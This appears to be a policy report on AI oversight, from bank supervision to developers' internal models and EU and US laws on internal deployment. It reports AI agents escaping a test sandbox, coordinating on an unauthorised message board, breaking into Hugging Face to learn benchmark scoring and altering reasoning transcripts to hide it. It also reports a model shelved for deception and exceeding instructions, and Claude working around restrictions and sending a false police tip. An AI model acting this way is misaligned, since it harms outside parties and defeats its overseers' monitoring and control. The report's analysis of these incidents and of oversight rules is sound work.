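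The examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. A media alert reproduced in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarises the paper's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports a further concern about dependence on suppliers. These findings agree with the survey. That agreement is useful because the survey relies on firms to describe themselves, while some of the FCA's examples come from supervisors who had looked inside the firms. But the examples can't show how common each fault is.

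Latham & Watkins expects supervisors to look more closely at AI and advises firms to compare each of their uses with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. That evidence may be an outsider's only way to judge an internal system.

Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone argues in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that insurers need different controls for the front and back office because the risks differ. Few of the rules for banks make this distinction. Model risk management depends instead on the technique and its importance to the bank.

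### Less oversight, but from whom?

For traditional models, supervision is nearly the opposite of what the displacement claim implies. A large American bank should list its internal default model in its inventory, have it independently validated and keep monitoring it, and an examiner can ask to see the results. A chatbot that gives pre-written answers falls outside the same guidance because it is rule-based software, even though thousands of customers use it. The bank's own checkers and its supervisors therefore probably see more of the default model than of the chatbot, although the public sees far less of it.

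For generative AI, however, the American exclusion covers customer chatbots and employee assistants equally, so supervisors have no more guidance for one than for the other. Customers can still complain about a chatbot's answers, though, as Jake Moffatt did, and journalists can test it. If a loan officer's assistant slightly misdescribes one kind of borrower, only the bank can notice. Continuing monitoring might reveal the error, but around half of British firms with detailed survey answers did not report doing it.

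British supervisors have more rules to draw on, because the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply whether or not the customer sees the system. Neither specifies which systems to inspect. The system with the least oversight is probably a generative tool that a small American bank rents from a supplier, rates as unimportant and uses to help decide who gets a loan.

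## Do AI developers keep their strongest models inside, and what has happened there?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which train language models that banks rent, both have unreleased models that are "far more powerful" than their public ones, according to Madison Mills's Axios report *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). (This is not the Mills who reviewed retail finance for the FCA.) More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. Some people in the debate would reserve future models for internal deployment, and others would stop training new ones.

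Reserving these models for staff out of caution about the public would be the kind of displacement the claim describes. But anonymous sources can show only that a debate exists, not how many of their colleagues agree, and "far more powerful" doesn't specify how large the difference is.

### How far ahead the internal models are

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has come closer to measuring the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed staffing, computing power, employee surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic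 in October 2026* (METR, 2026), includes a chart of Anthropic's public and internal models, which dates each internal version from the day when most employees could use it.

Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap between the best internal and best public models for each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model led by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average rises to 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back its public model Fable.

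Whether a 5-point lead is large depends on how fast the index normally rises. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, puts the rise at about 15.5 points a year before the model Opus 4.5 and 28.8 from then on. The rate was 67.4 when measured from the next model, Opus 4.6, but that figure depends on very few models. If both charts use the same scale, a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress at the slowest rate (5 ÷ 15.5 years), two months at the middle rate and four weeks at the fastest.

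Anthropic's staff seem to have been between one and four months ahead of the public. OpenAI had a longer lead with GPT-4, which it used internally for six months before release, although AI now progresses faster than it did then. The estimate for Anthropic may be too low. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, some teams may have used them before most employees could, and Axios was describing the situation two months later.

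### Why a model stays inside

Some of the gap is the time it takes to turn a model into a product, which developers would need even if the model were perfectly safe. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that they hold models back out of caution. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists what a developer has to do before a release: build filters and an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, deal with lawyers and publicity, and train the model for general use. Staff who want help with AI research can start earlier because they don't need a model that makes good slides.

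Developers build some models without intending to release them. OpenAI said one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research prototype it had not intended to release. Madison Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Competitive secrecy is harder to identify because a company has little reason to announce it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that Anthropic is careful about what its competitors learn, but not that it delays releases for the same reason. Still, a developer with such concerns has something to gain from a delay that it can truthfully explain in other ways.

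Two cases in 2026 do involve safety. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Its own employees had already been using the model for some time, and most had an early version by late February. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes a more settled arrangement, in which the same underlying model is offered as two products. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

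Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back.

| Model | Who could use it | Why it was not on general sale | Known use by staff |
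|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff and selected organisations | Risk of misuse | General work, from late February 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | Deception and exceeding instructions | Unclear |
| OpenAI's research prototype | OpenAI researchers | Never meant for release | Hacking tests; deactivated after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Research version of Claude | At least one Anthropic mathematician | No stated reason | Mathematical research |

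GPT-6.1 Astra would be the best example of displacement if OpenAI's staff kept using it for their work, but it is unclear whether they did. If OpenAI also shelved the model internally, its caution reduced both public and internal use. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was "in the company, or when we ship it to users", which suggests that OpenAI at least considered the internal risk.

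The Mythos case supports the displacement claim less than it first appears to. Anthropic never launched the model publicly, but its staff would have had it before the public even if it had. Caution therefore prolonged their near-exclusive access rather than causing it.

A developer that withholds its strongest model out of caution could still end up using more AI internally. It has a limited number of chips, which can serve customers or run its own research. If it doesn't sell the model, some chips that would have served customers may become available to staff. The developer could also use those chips to sell more of its older models, in which case internal use would not increase. Determining which happens would require data on how each developer divided its chips before and after deciding to withhold a model.

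### What a developer gains by using its own models

Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that developers would come to favour internal use even if they had no worries about the public. They reasoned that a model that can do some of the work of AI researchers speeds up the design of the next model, which can do more of it, so the company furthest ahead gains the most and extends its lead. Selling the model would let competitors use it too, which would give the leading companies reason to offer the public less and less. They expected some systems to stay internal for as long as they were in use.

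The lead a developer gains by keeping a model to itself depends on how much the model speeds up its research. In an invented example, two developers each make one unit of research progress a month until one trains a model that doubles its pace. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it makes 12 units while its rival makes 6. If it sells the model and the rival can use it just as well, both make 12, and the first developer earns some revenue but has no lead. In general, a model that multiplies the pace by s gives its owner a lead of (s − 1) × T units after T months of private use.

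METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. In the invented example, that range would put the lead after six months between 0.6 units, which is hardly worth the lost sales, and 11.4 units. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Lorica points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier research may not have sped up as much.

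METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. If that means 80% of the increase in speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. This is the best evidence so far that Stix and colleagues were right about the incentive, and it was not available when they wrote.

Anthropic's own figure was higher. Its safety document for Mythos Preview mentioned a fourfold rise in staff productivity. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, questions what that figure means. Taken literally, it would mean that Anthropic gains as much from the model as it would from having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. But employees may have been thinking only of the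 tasks where the model helps most. Even a true fourfold gain would not make models improve four times as fast, since experiments also need chips and time.

Stix and colleagues feared two outcomes if developers followed this incentive without oversight. One was losing control of "scheming" systems, which pursue their own aims and hide them from the people in charge. A developer might unknowingly use such a system to write training code or even do safety research. The system could then gain access to more computers and data, and influence later models, before anybody noticed.

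The other was concentration of power. If research sped up sharply in secret, one company might gain abilities that governments did not know about and could not match. Stix and colleagues thought this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or suddenly.

The risk of losing control of AI is easier to take seriously now that OpenAI has found deception in a model it had been about to sell. Finding it before release also shows that testing can work, at least when the deception is obvious enough. The risk of one company gaining too much power depends on more conditions. The company would have to stay ahead of its rivals, turn research progress into economic or political strength, and keep all this from officials. METR's study is slight evidence against the last condition because Anthropic let outsiders in, although it invited them and chose what they could publish.

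Developers also have financial reasons to release their models. The employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety and release models too soon. A developer with large bills needs revenue, and its newest model usually brings the highest price. Patel expects this pressure to weaken, because a company that believes it is close to superintelligence would value reaching it first more than another year of sales. He also thinks that developers may stop releasing stronger models to avoid a public backlash over jobs, which would be a political motive rather than a concern about harm to customers.

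### Whether employees are a safer first audience

Developers have traditionally tested a model just before releasing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued that this is too late. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the buyer, but an AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company that made it.

One argument for internal deployment is that someone has to use a new model first, and a small, trained staff is a better choice than the public. The company knows who its employees are, can see what they do and can dismiss them. If something goes wrong, it can turn the model off without cutting off customers.

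This reply is strong for deliberate misuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in a million seriously tries to carry out an attack with a model's help, and that the public version's safeguards stop 99% of these attempts. With 500 million users, there would be 500 attempts, and 5 would get past the safeguards. With 5,000 employees and no safeguards, the expected number is 0.005, a thousand times fewer. An employee may have more access than a customer, which makes each case worse, but probably not a thousand times worse.

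Misalignment, unlike misuse, doesn't require a malicious user. The risk depends on how many tasks the model does, how often it goes wrong and what it can access when it does. If a long task has a one in 100,000 chance of ending in a serious unauthorised action, a developer whose agents carry out a million such tasks should expect ten of these actions, however trustworthy its staff are. They may do more damage if the agents can change the company's code and training data than if the agents are working through a customer's account.

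How much withholding a model reduces the risk depends on the developer's reason for doing it. Anthropic limited Mythos mainly because the wrong people might use it, so restricting access to staff and vetted organisations addressed much of the risk. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour, and it could deceive an employee as easily as a customer.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. A requirement that applies only to releases would not make internal use safer, and could widen the gap between internal and released models.

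### Letting developers use only what they have released

Several writers want rules limiting when developers can use new models for internal research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that a developer should wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days during the wait. Brinton would set no fixed wait but would allow only released models to be used for internal research.

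They mainly argue that building a successor is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with a model, so a developer that doesn't trust its safeguards enough for public release shouldn't trust them for this either. Patel compares the current practice to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He also argues that the problems a developer must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build another. For instance, a monitor that can't catch a model helping with a bioweapon is unlikely to catch a group of agents tampering with training data.

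Releasing a model would also expose it to the public scrutiny that internal models lack and give everyone a better idea of what AI could do. In *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) argues that a developer should take the smaller risk before the larger one.

The subset argument is too simple, though. A developer releasing a model to the public has to prepare for millions of strangers, some of whom will spend weeks trying to get round its safeguards. Its own researchers don't pose that problem. A model could be honest and well behaved and still be unsafe to sell because it is too good at designing pathogens. Under a strict version of the rule, the developer could not use that model even to improve its defences.

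Patel deals with this by letting the public version differ from the internal one, so Anthropic could use Mythos for research as long as Fable was on sale. This is more practical, but it defeats part of the rule's purpose. The public would be testing the model with its safeguards on, while staff used it with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's systems. Public use would not reveal faults that appear only under those internal conditions.

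The rule would also increase what a developer loses by delaying a model. At present, a developer that spends three extra months on safeguards loses three months of sales. Under Patel's proposal, it would also lose three months of faster research. Patel welcomes that because slower research is one of his aims, but the added loss would give every developer a stronger reason to call a model ready before it is. Someone other than the developer would therefore need to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

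*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by proposing a required period of testing instead of a required release. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a set number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety tests. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and the auditor could allow an exception in an emergency. Training could continue in the meantime, because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

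This would deal with the risk of employees relying on an untested model, without requiring developers to sell a dangerous one. It would do little for transparency, since the public would learn nothing unless the auditor spoke publicly. Ten days of tests may also miss problems that develop slowly, so the proposal suggests longer waits for models whose faults appear only in long tasks or in large groups of agents.

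### Safeguards switched off

On 28 September 2026, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI and many co-authors published a paper on whether automating AI research could in the future cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. The co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

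According to Gioino, Chan said at a press briefing the next day that models currently inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not name any. He added that the evaluations developers publish may not be representative of where they actually use their models. Chan spoke alongside his GovAI colleague Sam Manning, and his remarks are not admissions by Pachocki or Clark.

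Chan does not work at a developer, and such a general statement is hard to check. The companies' accounts of their own incidents are better evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test that led to the break-in used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In a statement of 21 July, which it updated twice the following week, OpenAI (2026) says the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable research prototype. OpenAI ran them in an isolated environment, but they found a way out to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and broke into its systems to get them.

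Hugging Face was the main victim. Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach* reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models and datasets its users share. OpenAI later found that the intruding models had also got into four accounts on four other services. They used two of these accounts during the operation and only read the contents of the other two. Gioino counts a second company as breached, while OpenAI maintains that only Hugging Face had its whole platform compromised.

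By the companies' accounts, OpenAI's security team found unusual activity on its own network, but by the time it contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion and started to reconstruct what had happened. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July. The programmer Simon Willison notes that it still did not know then whose model had attacked it. OpenAI revealed whose it was five days later.

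Five days is quick compared with the financial cases, where AXA Rosenberg took nine months to tell its regulator about a known error. But OpenAI had little choice once its victim had gone public, so we can't tell from this case how quickly it would have disclosed a fault that only its own staff could see.

Earlier signs had also gone unnoticed. According to Gioino, the agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack.

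OpenAI had said in July that the models were intent on finding solutions to the benchmark, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers. An outside investigator with access to the agents' records was therefore useful even after the company had admitted what happened. Those records are not easy to interpret. Manning said the agents had tried to hide what they had done by altering transcripts of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable".

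OpenAI's later technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe, which is the most important finding for the displacement claim. OpenAI had deliberately left those safeguards off for its own tests, and Gioino reports that the monitoring it did have failed to flag what the agents were doing.

OpenAI reduced the models' refusals because it wanted to measure their full ability, but that doesn't explain the inadequate monitoring. A monitor can alert a person when an agent leaves its test environment without interfering with the test. OpenAI has since said it will strengthen monitoring and access controls in its research systems and accept somewhat slower research as a result.

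The models were under evaluation and not yet doing the company's work, so the incident is weaker evidence about everyday internal deployment. But in late September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped again, and it paused training for the second time in three months.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also said that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety.

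### Claude on real websites

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. Its second disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, also covered everyday work. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

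In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did not harm an investigation. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model that Anthropic also sells, and GPT-5.6 Sol was not the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. A rule limiting developers to released models would have kept OpenAI's prototype out of its research but would not have prevented the false tip. The risk came partly from what the models could access and how little anyone monitored them. Both depend on how the system is set up, and a developer can create these conditions with a model that anyone can buy.

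Philadelphia's police could see that the tip was worthless but, like Hugging Face, they learned who was responsible only when the developer told them.

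## Which laws reach AI that is never sold or released?

Whether a developer must answer to a regulator for something like the false police tip depends on what makes a law apply. Some laws apply when a company sells a product, some when anyone uses it, and others when it affects people. Cars are subject to all three kinds. A carmaker needs approval before it sells a new model, and a driver needs a licence to take any car on the road. Someone who carelessly runs over a pedestrian is liable even if they built the car at home and never meant to sell it.

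A law that applies only once an AI system is sold does not cover internal deployment, however powerful the system is. A law that applies at first use covers the system once staff start working with it. A law based on effects applies when someone loses a loan, a job offer or the security of their servers, regardless of who ran the software. The newer AI laws mix these triggers, sometimes within one sentence. Much of the argument over internal AI is therefore about which trigger a clause contains.

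The choice of trigger also matters for the displacement claim. If duties start at sale, a company can avoid them by keeping its system in-house, so the law itself could move AI out of public view. Companies do plan around such boundaries. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide to the EU's AI Act, advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. That advice concerns geography, but a company willing to rewrite its contracts to avoid the Act might also delay a release.

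### "For own use"

The AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that this plausibly covers a developer that gives its own staff an internal system, since the Act has no general exception for internal use.

Pistillo finds two other ways the Act could apply to AI that is never sold or released. The Act covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, so it could cover a developer's Paris office that uses a coding agent built by colleagues in California. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the system's output. The Act could therefore apply to an agent that runs only in a Californian data centre if the agent designs an experiment that the Paris office carries out. It is unclear how far this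 coverage extends, because "in the Union" has no clear meaning for a system that staff around the world share.

The Act's heavier duties for AI *systems* apply to listed high-risk uses such as hiring, so an internal coding agent could be covered by the Act and still have few obligations. The duties that matter most for AI developers concern the *model*, and those are harder to apply to internal use.

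### When does an internal model count as "on the market"?

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. But the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" such models and does not mention putting a model into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

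Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover a model even if the company never releases it. The article appeared on the legal site Lawfare in September, after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

Pistillo had already worked out how the Act's duties for models could apply even when nobody outside the company has used the model. To make a model useful to staff, the developer builds it into an AI system with tools, data and permissions. The European Commission agrees in its guidance that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is an AI system. Once staff start using that system, the developer has put it into service for its own use. Under Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market when its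 developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

However, the same recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a developer's own model from these duties when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Weil concludes that the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally. But under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

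Pistillo's reading seems stronger for the models that matter most here. The word "always" is hard to explain if the strongest models can use the exception too. Even without that word, a model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product, unlike one that drafts internal memos. Pistillo also points out that the opposite reading would oddly make the Act cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the strongest ones.

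The argument's weakness is that it depends on a recital. The EU's Court of Justice lets recitals help to interpret a law but not override its articles, and the articles refer only to placing models on the market. Pistillo himself treats the question as open.

### Two exemptions for research

The Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". If this exemption covered all of a developer's research, the Act would not apply to the most consequential internal uses.

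Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, arguing that the word "sole" rules out a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department. Another recital distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which loses its protection once the system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, research counts as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production in a pilot plant counts as product-oriented. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not an agent that improves the training of the next commercial model.

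The comparison is useful but not decisive, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Developers could also point to EU data protection law. Pistillo acknowledges that its recitals call for a broad reading of scientific research, one that includes technological development and privately funded work.

A separate exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo argues that this exemption ends when staff start using the system for work, because the developer has then put it into service. The exemption matters most for the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly happened during tests. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials outside the laboratory and does not obviously include an agent's accidental escape.

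### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how developers that sign it can meet the Act's duties. Several of its measures apply to work inside the company. Signatories should assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. They should treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. They should also describe in a Model Report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

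That report is due when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators will mainly see the company's safety framework, which describes its processes at a high level, and will learn little about what the model can do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their view, shared with Pistillo, that internal use can itself count as placing a model on the market. If it does, a report might be due when internal use begins. The Commission could settle this in guidance.

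Signatories also set their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore treat internal deployment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards to it, which would make more sense for misuse than for misalignment.

The Code's duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, so it can apply even if the developer never releases the model. OpenAI informed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

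### California and New York name internal use directly

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, need much less of this interpretation because they mention internal use. Kwon and Casper analysed both laws as they stood in January 2026 and found their provisions nearly identical. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report only when it does that. But both impose separate duties on large developers for models they use themselves.

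A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks. If it reports a safety incident, it must note whether the incident was associated with internal use.

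| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Developers must register with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for staff who report concerns | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks | No equivalent provision |

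Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose ten researchers at one company run a model day and night for a month, while 5,000 employees at another each use one for an hour a week. Either could count as extensive use, depending on whether the test is running time, number of users or how much the company relies on the model's work. A developer can choose the interpretation that suits it until a regulator objects.

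The public can read the frameworks, but neither law requires anyone to publish the quarterly summaries. California's officials may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's may share them with other government bodies. Even the officials receive only summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what a company has written.

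The reporting deadlines are also less useful for internal faults than they seem, because they can't make a company discover a fault sooner. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip to Philadelphia's police, and a 72-hour rule would have helped only after someone at the company had noticed it. The tip was also probably too minor to count as a critical safety incident.

Both laws apply only to developers of the most capable models, so a bank that uses a rented model to review loans has no duties under either. A Huxiu commentary reports that California counts computing power used for retraining towards its threshold, which should make it harder for a developer to stay below it by building a powerful model in stages. It also reports that Illinois goes further by making development itself a trigger for its AI safety law.

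### How bills in Congress treat internal use

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. It would require anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce to take part, and to hand over code, training data and the model on request. A company that builds a very large model only to automate its own research would arguably have to comply.

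However, the bill would enforce this mainly by banning the deployment of systems that don't comply, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that this ban wouldn't deter a company that never intends to release the system. The bill is meant to deal with scheming and loss of control, which could happen entirely within the developer's custody.

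The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would apply much earlier. As Reason described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Because the ban is on the systems themselves, it would cover those a company uses only internally, though by prohibiting them rather than overseeing them.

### Hiring and credit rules depend on who is affected

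Some older laws apply whether or not an AI system is sold or released. An American lender that turns down an applicant must give the main reasons, whether the decision came from an employee, a spreadsheet or a language model, and even if the applicant never saw the system. Employment discrimination law also covers a model that sorts job applications out of the applicants' sight.

The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes, which include recruiting staff and assessing an individual's creditworthiness. These organisations must monitor how the system works, tell people when it is used to make decisions about them, and have a competent person oversee it. Disclosure would address a central problem of back-office decisions, since applicants who know that a model assessed them have at least some idea what to complain about. However, the credit rules protect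 only individuals, so a model that scores companies for loans would generally fall outside them.

These duties are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the deadline for most of the listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, to 2 December 2027. The Act's transparency rules, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot, kept their original date of 2 August 2026. The EU has begun enforcing rules for AI that customers can see well before those for the hidden AI that decides whether they get a loan. This order is unfortunate, although data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about people.

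The rules also affect companies that only buy AI. As Jordan Mills explains, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the obligations of a provider. A bank that rents a general assistant to answer staff questions and later uses it to rank job applicants could have the same duties as a company that builds recruitment software.

| Law or bill | What makes it apply | Does it cover a system that only staff use? |
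|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Placing a model on the market | Disputed |
| EU AI Act: hiring and personal credit | Use in decisions about people | Yes; most duties start in December 2027 |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Release to others, and separately internal use | Yes, at the largest developers |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developing advanced AI for use in commerce | Yes, but the main penalty requires release |
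| Anti-discrimination law | Treating people unfairly | Yes |

### Three gaps, and what has changed

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses that recur in the newer AI laws. They wrote in January 2026, before the summer's break-ins and before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models.

The most basic problem is unclear scope. A developer might let an unreleased model run experiments for its next product. The company can call this research, but the model is also doing operational work because staff rely on its results every day. How the work is described could decide whether the EU's research exemption applies, or whether the use counts as "extensive" under California law. Little of this has been resolved since January, although the AI Office has now had to take a position on tests that affect outsiders.

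The laws also tend to rely on assessments made at particular moments, while internal systems change continuously. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, yet the company may never have had to report a change because it judged each one immaterial. For illustration, suppose each change makes the system 2% better at its tasks and the company reports only changes above 5%. After 20 working days the system is about 49% better (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49), but the company has reported nothing. If the rule were to compare each version with the last one assessed, the company would have to report the third change.

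The EU's Code comes closer to such a rule because it requires developers to update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance when it gets new tools. The developer still decides what is material, but the Commission can now check. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

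A regulator can use such powers only if it knows which companies and systems to examine, and Kwon and Casper identify this as a remaining gap. Under the federal Risk Evaluation Act, officials could demand a model's code and training data, but only from companies they already knew to be covered. A company could run a powerful internal system for years without officials finding out, unless an employee told them or the company released it. New York's register would at least identify the companies, though not the systems they use.

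In Europe this has improved somewhat. By late August 2026, according to Huxiu, the AI Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. The Office can send such broad requests without waiting for an accident to show which companies to ask. But it sent its most pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after those companies had already disclosed incidents.

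### The first test of the EU's rules

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies' agents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

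By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

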